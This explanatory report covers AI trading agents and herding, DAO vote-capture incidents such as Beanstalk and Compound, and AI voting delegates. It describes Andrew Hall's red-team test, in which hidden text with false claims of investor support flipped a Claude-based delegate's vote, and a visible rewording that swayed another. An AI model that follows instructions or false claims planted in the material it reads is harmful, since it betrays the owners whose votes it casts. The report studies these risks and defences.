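Some experiments suggest that AI agents could make markets calmer. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals in London, using language models as the traders instead. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. The price adjusts after each trade. A trader herds when it ignores its own signal and follows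 the majority of earlier trades.

In one version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders always do best to follow their own signal. In the other, the price adjusts too slowly, so traders can do better by following the crowd. The table shows how often people and AI agents followed their own signal completely, and how often they would have made the same trade whatever the signal.

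| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the signal, price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price adjusts fully | 19% | 9% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price adjusts slowly | 12% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in either version. When they ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd. The professionals herded only occasionally, in about 5% of their decisions in the first version and 6% in the second, according to a fuller breakdown in Hansen and Lee's (2026) conference slides. The difference in herding itself is therefore smaller than the table might suggest.

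The agents avoided herding partly because they made a mistake. In an example from the slides, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that it should sell because a bad signal made the asset worth 30. It left out the information in the earlier purchases. With that information, the asset was worth about 83 even after a bad signal, so the agent should have bought.

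In this version, Hansen and Lee told the agents when following the crowd would be profitable. The agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms will presumably also try to make their agents more profitable, so those agents may herd more than untuned models do.

The low rate of herding in the Federal Reserve experiment is compatible with the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Each agent in the experiment has a separate signal, so agents that rely on their own information often make different trades. In the simulation, nearly all the agents receive the same report, so those that act on it sell at the same time without imitating each other. Hansen and Lee say that their study does not cover the effects of many traders using the same model.

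In one test, the researchers changed the colours of the signals, which were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the colours' usual meanings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. In a market full of agents built on the older model, all of them would have made the same error at once, even though none was following the others. Both models are now old, and the newer one's result suggests that this particular error may disappear as models improve.

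Other studies of whole markets disagree about how calm agents are. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually traded close to an asset's true value in a setting where people tend to create bubbles. But their final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests less variety in their strategies. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tested 14 newer models and found familiar human habits, such as expecting recent price trends to continue and selling winning positions too early while keeping losing ones. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that the calm results may reflect the limited variety of agents in earlier experiments, and reports that behavior varies greatly between models. It is too early to assume that agents in general will either calm markets or disturb them.

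### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, where selling $12 million of shares in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. Wang and Saxena also tried deeper markets. In one five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. They compare that number of agents with about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September.

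That comparison makes a crash look easier than it would be, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of shares, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,700. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, as much as more than 26,000 average accounts. That is about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts, and all of it would have to be in the same stock. Even the 400 agents in the thinner market hold as much as about 7,000 average accounts. Robinhood's customers could perhaps crash a small stock popular with their agents, but they are unlikely to have enough money in any large one. This could change if the accounts grow or if professional funds start using similar agents.

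The simulation also leaves out much of what happens in a real market. Its value traders know that the share is worth exactly $100, and they never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. Real buyers might withdraw until they knew whether the report was true, which would make the crash deeper or longer. Other omissions could make the crash milder. The company might deny the report, and many owners would hold other stocks or use agents that sell only part of a position. It is hard to say which of these simplifications matters most.

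One of the simulation's shortcuts, using selling rates from the headline test, held up in a further test. The researchers instead had Luna make more than 10,000 separate decisions during the ten minutes after the report, at prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the measured rates. This supports the simulation's account of how the model behaves, but not of how other investors would respond.

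Regulators take the possibility seriously but don't treat it as established. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026). She also asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, in case faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". Wang and Saxena describe this as a warning that autonomous agents could trigger a meltdown, but Breeden's wording was more conditional. She also said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

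The Bank of England is looking for better evidence. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and told lawmakers it was running scenario analysis and simulations. The Bank is also a partner in *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and two central banks are building a simulated market for AI portfolio managers. They plan to compare these managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and to find out which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. As of June, the project had not published any results.

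## How a DAO votes and how votes have been captured

DAO members vote with governance tokens, which anyone can usually buy on an exchange. A newcomer can therefore gain as much influence over the shared treasury as a long-standing member.

### From forum post to payment

Suppose a member wants the DAO to pay a team of programmers $200,000 from its treasury. The member usually starts by posting the idea on a forum or chat channel, and many DAOs then hold an informal poll. Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026), in *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*, describe the poll as a way to filter out ideas with little support. But the poll is often optional. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs on Ethereum and found that members can skip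 it even at Uniswap and Aave, which regularly hold such polls.

The formal proposal has a written description and code that will run if the vote succeeds. Here, the code would name the programmers' wallet and the amount. To keep out spam, most DAOs accept proposals only from members who control a minimum number of votes or from a small trusted group.

Members can vote themselves or assign their votes to a delegate, a person or program that votes for them. Delegated tokens stay in the owner's wallet, and the owner can change delegates or sell the tokens at any time. Before voting starts, many DAOs take a vote snapshot, a record of how many votes each wallet controls. Tokens that someone buys or delegates after the snapshot don't count in that vote.

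Voting usually lasts several days, and nearly all DAOs show the running count. In most of them, a proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and the votes in favour reach the quorum, the minimum number needed for a decision to count. It then enters a timelock, a fixed delay between approval and execution. When the delay ends, anyone can trigger the proposal's code. If the proposal was to pay programmers, for example, the smart contract then pays them. The contract checks that the proposal followed the rules, but not whether the payment is sensible.

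Under Uniswap's settings as of March 2024, a proposal that passed took more than nine days: nearly two before voting started, nearly six of voting, and two in the timelock. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), lists these settings.

### Binding votes and polls that people carry out

Half of the 48 DAOs hold binding votes on the blockchain. The other half vote off-chain through a website called Snapshot, which is separate from the vote snapshot. Members sign their votes with their wallets but pay no transaction fee. The result doesn't move any money, so a few trusted people have to carry out the decision, usually through a multi-signature wallet, which makes a payment only when enough of its keyholders sign.

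These keyholders can refuse to carry out a theft, but they can also ignore a legitimate decision they dislike. Two of the DAOs, CoW and SuperRare, reduce their dependence on keyholders by letting anyone submit the result of a vote along with a deposit. If somebody disputes the result, holders of another project's token decide who is right, and the loser forfeits the deposit. Members then have to trust those token holders.

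Free off-chain voting attracts more people. Uniswap uses both off-chain polls and binding on-chain votes, and Pahari and colleagues found that more members take part in the polls but the binding votes involve far more tokens. Large holders may skip the polls because the results aren't binding.

### Who votes

Feichtinger and colleagues examined the five most recent executed votes at each of 26 DAOs, as of March 2024. On average, only 5% of the token supply was used to vote. Turnout ranged from under 1% at Arbitrum, which runs a network on top of Ethereum, to 47% at Curve, an exchange whose members must lock up their tokens to vote.

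*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent data, from blockchain records of 1 September 2025. In the 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting, an average of only 21% of outstanding tokens were registered. This figure measures eligibility, so turnout must be lower.

This is partly because many owners keep their tokens where voting is difficult. Centralised exchanges such as Binance hold over 10% of outstanding tokens on average, and lending services and blockchain-based exchanges hold another 3.5%. In 2022, Binance registered its customers' Uniswap tokens to vote, then reversed the decision after a public outcry and called it a mistake.

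The votes that remain are concentrated. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders have more than half the voting power. Delegation often concentrates votes further, because a wallet can usually assign its votes to only one delegate. Insiders can also dominate. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which project owners, developers and other contributors had enough votes, on average, to decide the outcome alone in 7.54% of cases.

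Concentrated voting power can help or hurt a DAO under attack. One attentive large holder can defeat a hostile proposal, but if that holder misses the vote or takes a bribe, the small holders may not have enough votes to stop it.

### What it costs to win a vote

An attacker needs more votes than the opponents cast and enough to meet the quorum. If the token supply is S, opponents cast a share t of it, and the quorum is a share q, the attacker needs about:

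votes needed = max(tS, qS)

Suppose a DAO has one billion tokens worth $1 each and a 4% quorum. If holders of 5% of the tokens vote against an attacker's proposal, the attacker needs just over 50 million tokens to pass it. Those tokens are worth about $50 million, while the whole supply is worth $1 billion. If holders of only 1% vote against, the attacker needs 40 million tokens to meet the quorum. If holders of 20% vote against, the attacker needs just over 200 million.

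Raising the quorum to 10% would double the cost of the attack in the first example. But if holders normally vote with only about 5% of tokens, almost no legitimate proposal would pass. Higher turnout gives better protection, but a DAO can't raise turnout by changing a number in its contract.

The attacker needs to control the $50 million for a while, but the attack can cost much less. The table compares three ways to get the votes.

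| Method | What the attacker must have | What the attacker pays or risks | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | $50 million | Trading fees and any fall in the token's price | Large purchases push up the price |
| Borrowing | Other assets as collateral | Interest: about $137,000 for ten days at 10% a year | Few tokens may be available to borrow |
| Flash loan | No collateral | A fee | The attacker must repay within the same transaction |

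Suppose the attacker buys the tokens for $50 million, takes $30 million from the treasury, and sells the tokens after their price has fallen by 40%. The attacker loses $20 million on the tokens, leaving a profit of $10 million before fees. If the price falls by 60% or more, there is no profit. An attacker who borrows the tokens doesn't bear this loss, because the loan is repaid in tokens.

A treasury is therefore a better target if it holds assets that keep their value after an attack. In March 2024, Uniswap's treasury held only its own governance token. The treasury of Ampleforth, a much smaller project, held other assets worth about five times as much as all the votes its members had delegated. Anyone who could buy a majority of those votes at the market price stood to gain far more than they spent, unless other holders delegated more tokens in time.

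A captured vote can put customers' deposits at risk as well as the treasury. Fabi and colleagues distinguish the treasury from these deposits, which a DAO can't budget as its own money. But a DAO that controls a lending service may be able to change the service's code or rules. In May 2022, an attacker passed a harmful rule change at Fortress Loans, manipulated its reference price, and extracted about $3 million from its lending markets.

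An attacker may not need to control any tokens if they can bribe delegates. Delegates often vote with far more tokens than they own, so they lose little if a bad decision destroys the token's value. Feichtinger and colleagues argue that bribing them could therefore be much cheaper than bribing the owners, although well-known delegates risk their reputation and possibly prosecution.

### Beanstalk and the one-transaction majority

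Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, had an emergency function that let a two-thirds majority execute a proposal early. The proposal had to be at least 24 hours old, but newly acquired voting power counted immediately. On 17 April 2022, an attacker exploited this by using a flash loan to take control.

The attacker had already submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the contract with the malicious code was not yet on the blockchain, so members couldn't inspect it. After the waiting period, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get voting tokens, reached the two-thirds majority, executed the proposal and repaid the loan. This all happened in a single transaction, so nobody had time to vote against it.

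The attack caused about $182 million in damage, of which the attacker kept around $76 million, according to Feichtinger and colleagues. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* says the attacker took the whole $182 million, but Fabi and colleagues put the amount taken at about $77 million, so the larger figure is probably the total damage.

### Tornado Cash and the replaced code

In May 2023, an attacker won a vote at Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency payments come from, by misleading its members. The attacker bought some governance tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted, and they approved it.

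The new proposal contained a function that could delete its own contract. After the vote, the attacker used it to delete the contract and put different code in its place. The DAO had approved the contract rather than a fixed copy of its code, so the replacement had the same authority. The replacement code gave the attacker about 1.2 million governance tokens, enough to control the DAO.

Fabi and colleagues count the takeover as unsuccessful because the community later regained control, while Feichtinger and colleagues count it as a success because the attacker was able to withdraw tokens. A member who had read only the description would have had no reason to vote against the proposal. A careful reader of the code could have found the delete function, but not the malicious code that was swapped in later.

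### Compound and the last 34 minutes

At Compound, a lending service, a holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys spent months trying to get the DAO to put some of its COMP governance tokens into a vault called goldCOMP. Their campaign didn't depend on a software flaw. Their first proposal, in May 2024, fell short of a quorum, and members rejected a second in July. A third, for about $25 million in tokens, passed on 28 July.

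Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 wallets that had built up their holdings over four months. About 564,000 tokens came through four centralised exchanges, and the group borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Forum members suspected the group of holding around 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

The proposal received 682,191 votes in favour, 82% of them in the last 34 minutes. It won by fewer than 50,000, so opponents must have cast more than 632,000. Compound has 10 million tokens, so support of about 6.8% beat opposition of about 6.3%. Opponents who trusted the forum's estimate would have thought they had almost twice as many votes as they needed. The group could see the running count and hold back votes without opponents knowing how many.

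The proposal was cancelled before it took effect, so the tokens stayed in the treasury. The vote had followed the DAO's rules, but many members regarded it as an attack because of what it would have done with their money.

People, not AI agents, planned and caused these three incidents. The weaknesses they exploited would exist whether the voters were humans or programs.

### What the safeguards fix and what they cost

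A vote snapshot taken before voting starts would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, because a flash loan lasts only one transaction. It wouldn't have stopped the Compound group, which bought most of its tokens well in advance. A snapshot can also hurt defenders. If it's taken one block after a hostile proposal, which is only seconds later, members can't delegate their unused tokens in time to oppose it. Delaying the snapshot by a few days solves this but slows every decision.

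In November 2023, a snapshot helped members of Indexed Finance, an inactive project, protect the money left in its treasury. After narrowly defeating one attempt to seize the money, they proposed locking it away forever in case of another. A second attacker then bought enough tokens to win a new vote, but only after the snapshot for the members' proposal, and so could not vote on it. The members' proposal would also take effect first. Faced with getting nothing, the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues say luck played a part, because the first attacker had bought too few tokens.

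A timelock gives people time to withdraw their deposits or sell their tokens before a decision takes effect. But it can't reject a bad proposal, so the DAO also needs someone who can cancel it. Pahari and colleagues found that nine of the DAOs with binding votes had no timelock, while the others waited one to three days. A DAO might want a way around the delay in an emergency, but Beanstalk's emergency function shows that this is dangerous if anyone with enough borrowed votes can use it.

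A guardian is a person or group with the power to cancel proposals, often through a multi-signature wallet. Guardians are probably the most effective defence against bought votes. Of ten attacks in which people acquired tokens to win a vote, five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. Compound's members voted to appoint a guardian after the July attack. A guardian is useful only if it monitors proposals. Yuan Finance had one that could have cancelled a malicious proposal but didn't.

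A guardian can also overrule honest voters. At Venus, another lending service, a majority of votes supported handing control of the treasury to a new group, and the guardian cancelled the proposal. That saved the treasury, but the guardian could use the same power to block any decision it dislikes. A DAO that adopts this protection becomes less decentralised, because a few people can overrule its members.

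Rules for the end of a vote have smaller drawbacks. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the quorum late, which delays the result. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting, so supporters have to vote earlier. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal, because opponents would have had time to respond to the late votes.

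Some DAOs count only tokens that their owners have locked up for weeks or years, so attackers can't sell before the price falls. A study of voting power by Pahari and colleagues found no attack through bought tokens on any DAO that used such locks. However, many owners don't want to lock up their tokens for up to four years, so they use an intermediary that locks the tokens for them, gives them a tradable substitute and keeps the votes. This has concentrated voting power at Curve, where one intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of it.

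A DAO can also limit how much of its treasury one proposal may spend. As with an agent's cap per trade, this works only if total spending is limited too, because an attacker can submit several proposals. The limit must also be hard to remove. At Atlantis Loans in June 2023, an attacker's proposal granted control privileges instead of spending money, and the attacker later used those privileges to take about $1.16 million.

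Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had all three weaknesses that made the Compound attack possible: newly bought tokens carried votes immediately, nothing prevented a last-minute surge, and there was no guardian. The researchers chose their sample in 2024, so some of these DAOs may have changed their rules since.

### AI systems that find flaws in contracts

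AI systems can search smart contract code for mistakes. Anthropic's 2025 study of smart contracts and later tests show that AI agents can write working attacks on many contracts that thieves have already exploited, and can sometimes find flaws that nobody had reported. The tests used simulated copies of blockchains, so they didn't put anyone's money at risk. Success on old attacks can overstate an agent's ability if its model's training data described them, so finding new flaws is stronger evidence.

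This could help DAO members check a proposal's code before they approve it. In September 2021, Compound's members passed a proposal with a programming error that let some users claim extra tokens worth about $147 million, according to Fabi and colleagues. A good code review might have caught that error, the delete function at Tornado Cash, and the emergency function at Beanstalk. It would have found nothing wrong at Compound in 2024, because the code did what the description said.

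Of the 28 attacks on DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues collected, 14 involved control of tokens and only 9 exploited flaws in code or in a connected service. Yet professional audits focus almost entirely on code. Cheaper AI audits would strengthen code security, which already gets the most attention, but would not fix low turnout or hidden token holdings.

Attackers can use the same tools. If an AI system finds a flaw in a contract that only a Uniswap-style vote can change, the repair takes more than nine days, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it immediately, without waiting for a vote. A guardian with the power to pause the contract can block attacks during that wait, but members then depend on the guardian even more.

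## AI systems as DAO voters, delegates and advisers

Most DAO members don't vote, because reading proposals and forum threads takes hours and a member with few tokens rarely changes the result. Language models can read the same material in seconds, and several projects have used them to advise members or vote on their behalf.

### Four roles for a model

When a model only summarises proposals, members still decide, but those who read nothing else won't know what the summary leaves out. A model can also weigh the arguments and recommend a vote, though the member can ignore the recommendation. A personal delegate casts the vote according to its owner's stated preferences, and the owner may find out about the vote only afterwards. In the most powerful role, a model decides for the whole DAO, and software carries out the decision without a human vote.

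Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose reaching that last role in three steps. First, members score each proposal against fixed criteria. Next, AI agents that imitate groups such as users or experts do the scoring, and members accept or reject the result. Finally, the agents' scores become the decision. They tested the fully automated design only by replaying past votes.

Xia and colleagues find that no current DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents can control. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because a wallet address doesn't show whether a person or a program is using it.

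### From preferences to a vote

A personal delegate has to learn what its owner wants. Event Horizon, a service that let its users direct a shared pool of votes, asked them a few questions about their preferences, which took under two minutes. For each proposal, its program gave the model these preferences, the proposal's text and, in later versions, the forum discussion. The model chose an option and wrote a reason for it. Users could preview the vote and tell the agent to change it, according to Event Horizon (2024).

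Many delegates leave the weighing of preferences to the model. Jansen and Verdot's method makes it explicit. Each criterion j has a weight w(j), and the model gives each option k a score e(k, j) from 0 to 100 for how well it meets that criterion. The option with the highest total wins:

S(k) = sum over all criteria of w(j) × e(k, j)

Suppose a DAO is deciding whether to pay programmers $200,000, and a member cares most about a safe treasury.

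| Criterion | Weight | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe treasury | 0.5 | 30 | 70 |
| Growth | 0.3 | 80 | 30 |
| Decentralisation | 0.2 | 60 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | 51 | 54 |

The delegate votes no. If the member had given safety and growth a weight of 0.4 each, yes would have won 56 to 50. Few people know their priorities that precisely, and a two-minute questionnaire is unlikely to reveal them. The proposal's author could also win the vote by adding a paragraph about financial controls that raises the first score from 30 to 40. Event Horizon reports that users complained about having to be overly specific before their agents understood them.

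### How often AI votes match past results

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter using GPT-4o-mini on 3,382 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. The agent received each proposal along with an analysis of forum opinion, similar past proposals, market data and the votes cast so far. It had to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

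The size of this gap depends on how you average the human figure. The 76.6% is an average across people who voted at least five times, so an occasional voter counts as much as a regular one. The paper also gives human agreement for four types of proposal. Weighting those figures by the number of proposals of each type gives a human average of about 88%, only four or five points below the agent.

The paper also reports nearly equal scores for the agent (0.912) and humans (0.908). The agent's score is the average share of voting power that chose the same option as the agent. Most votes are lopsided, with an average of 94% of voting power behind the winning option, so any voter who usually sides with the majority will score around 0.9. The human figure may also be mislabelled, because it matches the agent's own score when every voter counts equally regardless of tokens (0.9083), and the reported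 human median matches the agent's median under the same count. If so, both figures measure the agent's agreement with voters, with and without weighting by tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how well humans did.

Comparing an agent with a simple rule is a harder test than comparing it with the average voter. If 93% of proposals passed, a program that always voted yes would beat the agent. Capponi and colleagues don't report the pass rate, but Jansen and Verdot's data allow this comparison. Jansen and Verdot replayed 102 votes from one organisation, PowerDAO, which had accepted 70 of the proposals and rejected 32. The table adds two simple rules to the three models they tested. The last column weights errors as they do, with 10 points for approving a proposal the DAO rejected and 1 point for rejecting one it accepted.

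| Voter | Agreement with the DAO | Approved, of 70 accepted | Approved, of 32 rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 68.6% | 70 | 32 | 320 |
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 56 | 20 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 32 | 8 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 24 | 3 | 76 |
| Always no | 31.4% | 0 | 0 | 70 |

A program that always votes yes agreed with the DAO more often than any model did. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5 may be preferable where wrong approvals are expensive, but rejecting every proposal would do even better by their own measure. GPT-5 distinguished somewhat between proposals, approving 34% of those the DAO accepted and 9% of those the DAO rejected.

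The DAO-AI agent was much less accurate on close votes, where a delegate's choice matters most. In 156 votes where the winner had no more than 60% of the voting power, it picked the winner 54% of the time. In the 118 of these with a yes-or-no choice, it picked the winner 58% of the time, which random guessing could also produce. Capponi and colleagues say the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in close votes, but they give no figure for human voters in those votes. The agent still matched 91.7% of outcomes without seeing the running count or the discussion, so its overall accuracy did not depend on copying the count.

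Agreement with a DAO's decisions doesn't show whether those decisions were good. A delegate that matched every result would have supported the Compound group's $25 million proposal in July 2024. Capponi and colleagues therefore also looked at market reactions. In yes-or-no votes, the token's price rose after 46% to 52% of the agent's choices and 46% to 48% of the actual decisions. These figures had to be similar because the agent and the DAO nearly always chose the same option. A price change over a few days is also weak evidence about a decision meant to help the organisation for years.

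### Building and breaking a delegate

Shareholders also face more proposals than they want to read. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its outside voting advisers with an AI system for $7 trillion in client assets. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes how he built two such systems and then attacked them.

Hall based his personal delegate on Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it a description of his views, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He asked it about a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting against, for reasons he agreed with. Hall then added a message in invisible characters, which a model can still read. The message told the model to vote in favour and falsely claimed that large investors and the main advisory firms supported the proposal.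 The delegate changed its recommendation to a vote in favour.

This attack combined prompt injection with false evidence. Software could stop this version by deleting invisible characters before the model reads the text. Hall says advanced models often detect such messages, and he doesn't report how many attempts succeeded.

Hall changed his second system's position with a visible edit to a proposal. This system used Claude Sonnet 4 and followed the principles of ISS, one of the two firms that dominate shareholder voting advice. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, although small changes to those instructions noticeably altered the rate. Like ISS, it opposed a proposal that Disney publish a report on its diversity programmes, but it switched to support when Hall added a section calling the subject a priority for institutional investors. The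 detailed instructions provided some protection, because a version without them changed its position in response to more kinds of rewording.

Hall's experiment shows that an author can word a proposal to sway a model, but none of the DAO captures described earlier depended on this. Misleading text also fooled people at Tornado Cash. However, an author can privately test wordings on a model before submitting the proposal, as an attacker can with a trading agent.

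Hall recommends telling the model to judge what a proposal requires and to discount claims about who supports it. He also wants users to get a warning if small changes in wording reverse the advice. Software could check for this by rewriting each proposal several times in neutral language and comparing the answers, though each vote would then need several times as much computation. Hall still advises against letting a model vote alone.

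### Event Horizon's agents at Arbitrum

Event Horizon put AI delegates into Arbitrum, a large DAO. In September 2024, Arbitrum's members agreed to delegate 7 million ARB tokens from the treasury to Event Horizon's voter pool for a year, according to L2BEAT, a research organisation that also votes as a delegate. The aim was to give small holders a meaningful say. Anyone could get a free pass to vote in the pool, which then cast all its tokens for the winning option.

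Few people used Event Horizon at first. A delegate on Arbitrum's forum recalled that the service had predicted more than 2,600 voters, but Event Horizon's *The mission* reports an average of 10 to 15 per proposal in the first six months. The service then switched to AI agents, and had about 150 within two weeks. In one vote on a grant programme, 79 agents supported the proposal and 17 opposed it, and a handful of the votes against followed direct instructions from users, according to Event Horizon.

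Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing their users with 95% accuracy would be better than ten people voting for themselves. But the 95% was hypothetical, and Event Horizon treated continued use as a sign that users were satisfied. The direction of the errors also matters. If 520 of 1,000 members want a proposal to pass and the agents misread 5% of members on each side, about 518 agents vote yes and the proposal passes. If all 50 errors turn a yes into a no, only 470 vote yes and it fails. Errors are more likely to lean in one direction if the agents share a model.

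The pool also suffered a Sybil attack, in which one person uses several accounts to pose as different people. The pool had about 30 voters at the time, so if their votes counted equally, anyone with 16 accounts could have directed all 7 million tokens, worth about $3.5 million at the exchange rate Event Horizon used.

In response, Event Horizon required everyone to vote through an agent, began tracking IP addresses, and gave itself the power to freeze suspicious agents and read users' conversations with them. These measures make it harder for one person to pose as many voters, but they also let Event Horizon decide whose agents vote. Event Horizon admitted that this was more centralised and said it was justified because the voting power was free. It promised that users could override their agents, but one user wrote that every attempt had failed.

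Nobody has shown that Event Horizon misused these powers. A separate group held the tokens and could veto the pool's votes, and Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever it was likely to decide a close vote. Human delegates can also ignore the people they represent, but a token holder can then delegate to someone else. Event Horizon's users could only leave, because the tokens they were directing belonged to the DAO.

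Whoever writes the summaries also has influence. When Event Horizon's pool voted against a treasury programme, Event Horizon published the reasons of nine voters, most of whom were in favour. Voters who gave no reason may explain the difference, but a member who read only the published reasons could easily have misjudged the result.

In May 2025, L2BEAT asked Arbitrum's members to vote on the switch to AI agents, which the original mandate had not covered. In June, members chose to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB, and the group holding the tokens began returning the other 6.9 million to the treasury, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. Event Horizon supported the cut, as did its own pool, with 189 votes for it, 25 for no change and 3 for ending the delegation, according to a post in the same thread.

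L2BEAT argued that 100,000 ARB was enough for users to feel involved but too little to make the pool worth capturing. Divided among the 218 votes cast, that amount came to about 460 ARB each, or $230 at Event Horizon's earlier exchange rate. The original proposal had described even $500 worth of tokens as "a drop in the bucket". The cap therefore removed much of the risk of capture, but it also removed most of the extra influence that was supposed to attract small holders.

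The agents could still be useful as advisers. Before a vote on lowering one of Arbitrum's quorums from 5% to 4.5%, they produced a report in which 178 of 191 agents supported the change. The report also included a simulated debate, which produced a suggestion to make the change temporary. Delegates can use such a report to inform their own votes without giving the agents any tokens.

### Closures and survivors

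The blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* says that Event Horizon's delegation expired around September 2025 without renewal, effectively ending the project. The forum record shows that members had already cut the delegation by vote in June. The pool also stayed active after September, recording 385 votes in an Arbitrum council election that ended on 3 December, according to Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025). It voted again in 2026 on a treasury transfer described in Entropy's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026). It is unclear whether the pool still operates.

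The blog post also says the agents processed over $204 million in votes, but Event Horizon had reported that figure in October 2024, before it introduced voting agents. The figure counts the same voting power again each time the pool votes, so it doesn't show how much money the agents controlled.

The post also quotes explanations from two other services that closed. x23.ai, which used AI to summarise proposals and follow delegates across 29 DAOs, shut down on 21 September 2025 and said it was moving towards products with "clearer, repeatable value". Tally, which provided voting software to more than 500 projects, shut down in March 2026. Its chief executive said that "Gensler and Biden were just better for crypto", referring to the former SEC head and the former president. The post interprets this to mean that DAOs had less reason to pay for governance tools once the legal pressure eased.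 Tally was not mainly an AI service, and neither company cited bad advice from a model. The closures show that it is hard to make money from helping DAOs vote, but they provide little evidence about how well AI systems vote.

### Personal assistants or one allocator

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed personal AI agents that learn their owners' preferences and vote on their behalf. The argument for these agents is strongest when they are compared with current DAO voting, where turnout is low and a few large holders often decide the result. An imperfect agent might represent a small holder better than a delegate who has never heard of them.

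Buterin also warned in September 2025 against letting a single AI system allocate funds. He expected applicants to plant jailbreaks (text that gets a model to break its rules) wherever the system might read them. He preferred an open market in which anyone can submit a model and a human jury can check its output.

Personal agents don't solve this problem if most of them run on the same model, because one successful wording could then change thousands of votes. Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80% of shareholder votes, with companies and activists studying each one to learn which phrases influence its votes. This risk is still theoretical for DAOs, although the forecasting study described earlier suggests that adding similar agents would not help much. Human advice is also concentrated. ISS and Glass Lewis have over 90% of the market for shareholder voting advice, and research suggests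 that an ISS recommendation may shift the vote by 20 percentage points.

Hall proposes letting users choose from models with different outlooks, though different models can still make the same mistake. Jansen and Verdot would instead treat scores far from the average as signs of manipulation and discard them. This works against a few dishonest agents, but if a proposal fools most agents, the rule could discard the scores of those that noticed the problem.

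### Outdated preferences and floods of proposals

A member who tells an agent to favour growth may want to protect the treasury after a market crash, but the agent will keep voting for growth until the member changes the instruction. Event Horizon's agents continued voting indefinitely, which the company considered an advantage because an attacker would need more fake accounts to outvote them. The harm is plausible but unproven, because it is unknown how often agents vote on outdated preferences.

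Human delegation has the same weakness, since a holder can assign votes to a delegate and forget about it for years. An expiry date would make members confirm their preferences, but turnout would fall if many didn't bother. An agent could instead keep voting on routine matters and consult its owner about large payments or close decisions, such as the 51 to 54 result in the example above. The owner would then answer a few questions a month instead of reading every proposal.

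AI also makes proposals easier to write, which could leave delegates and voters with too many to read. A delegate who spends ten minutes on each of 300 proposals needs 50 hours. This risk, too, is hypothetical so far. DAOs usually require a minimum number of tokens to submit a proposal, which limits spam but also keeps out small holders with good ideas. According to Event Horizon, every proposal at Arbitrum needs the support of a large delegate. Event Horizon suggests that its agents could assess an almost unlimited number of proposals and produce a short list.

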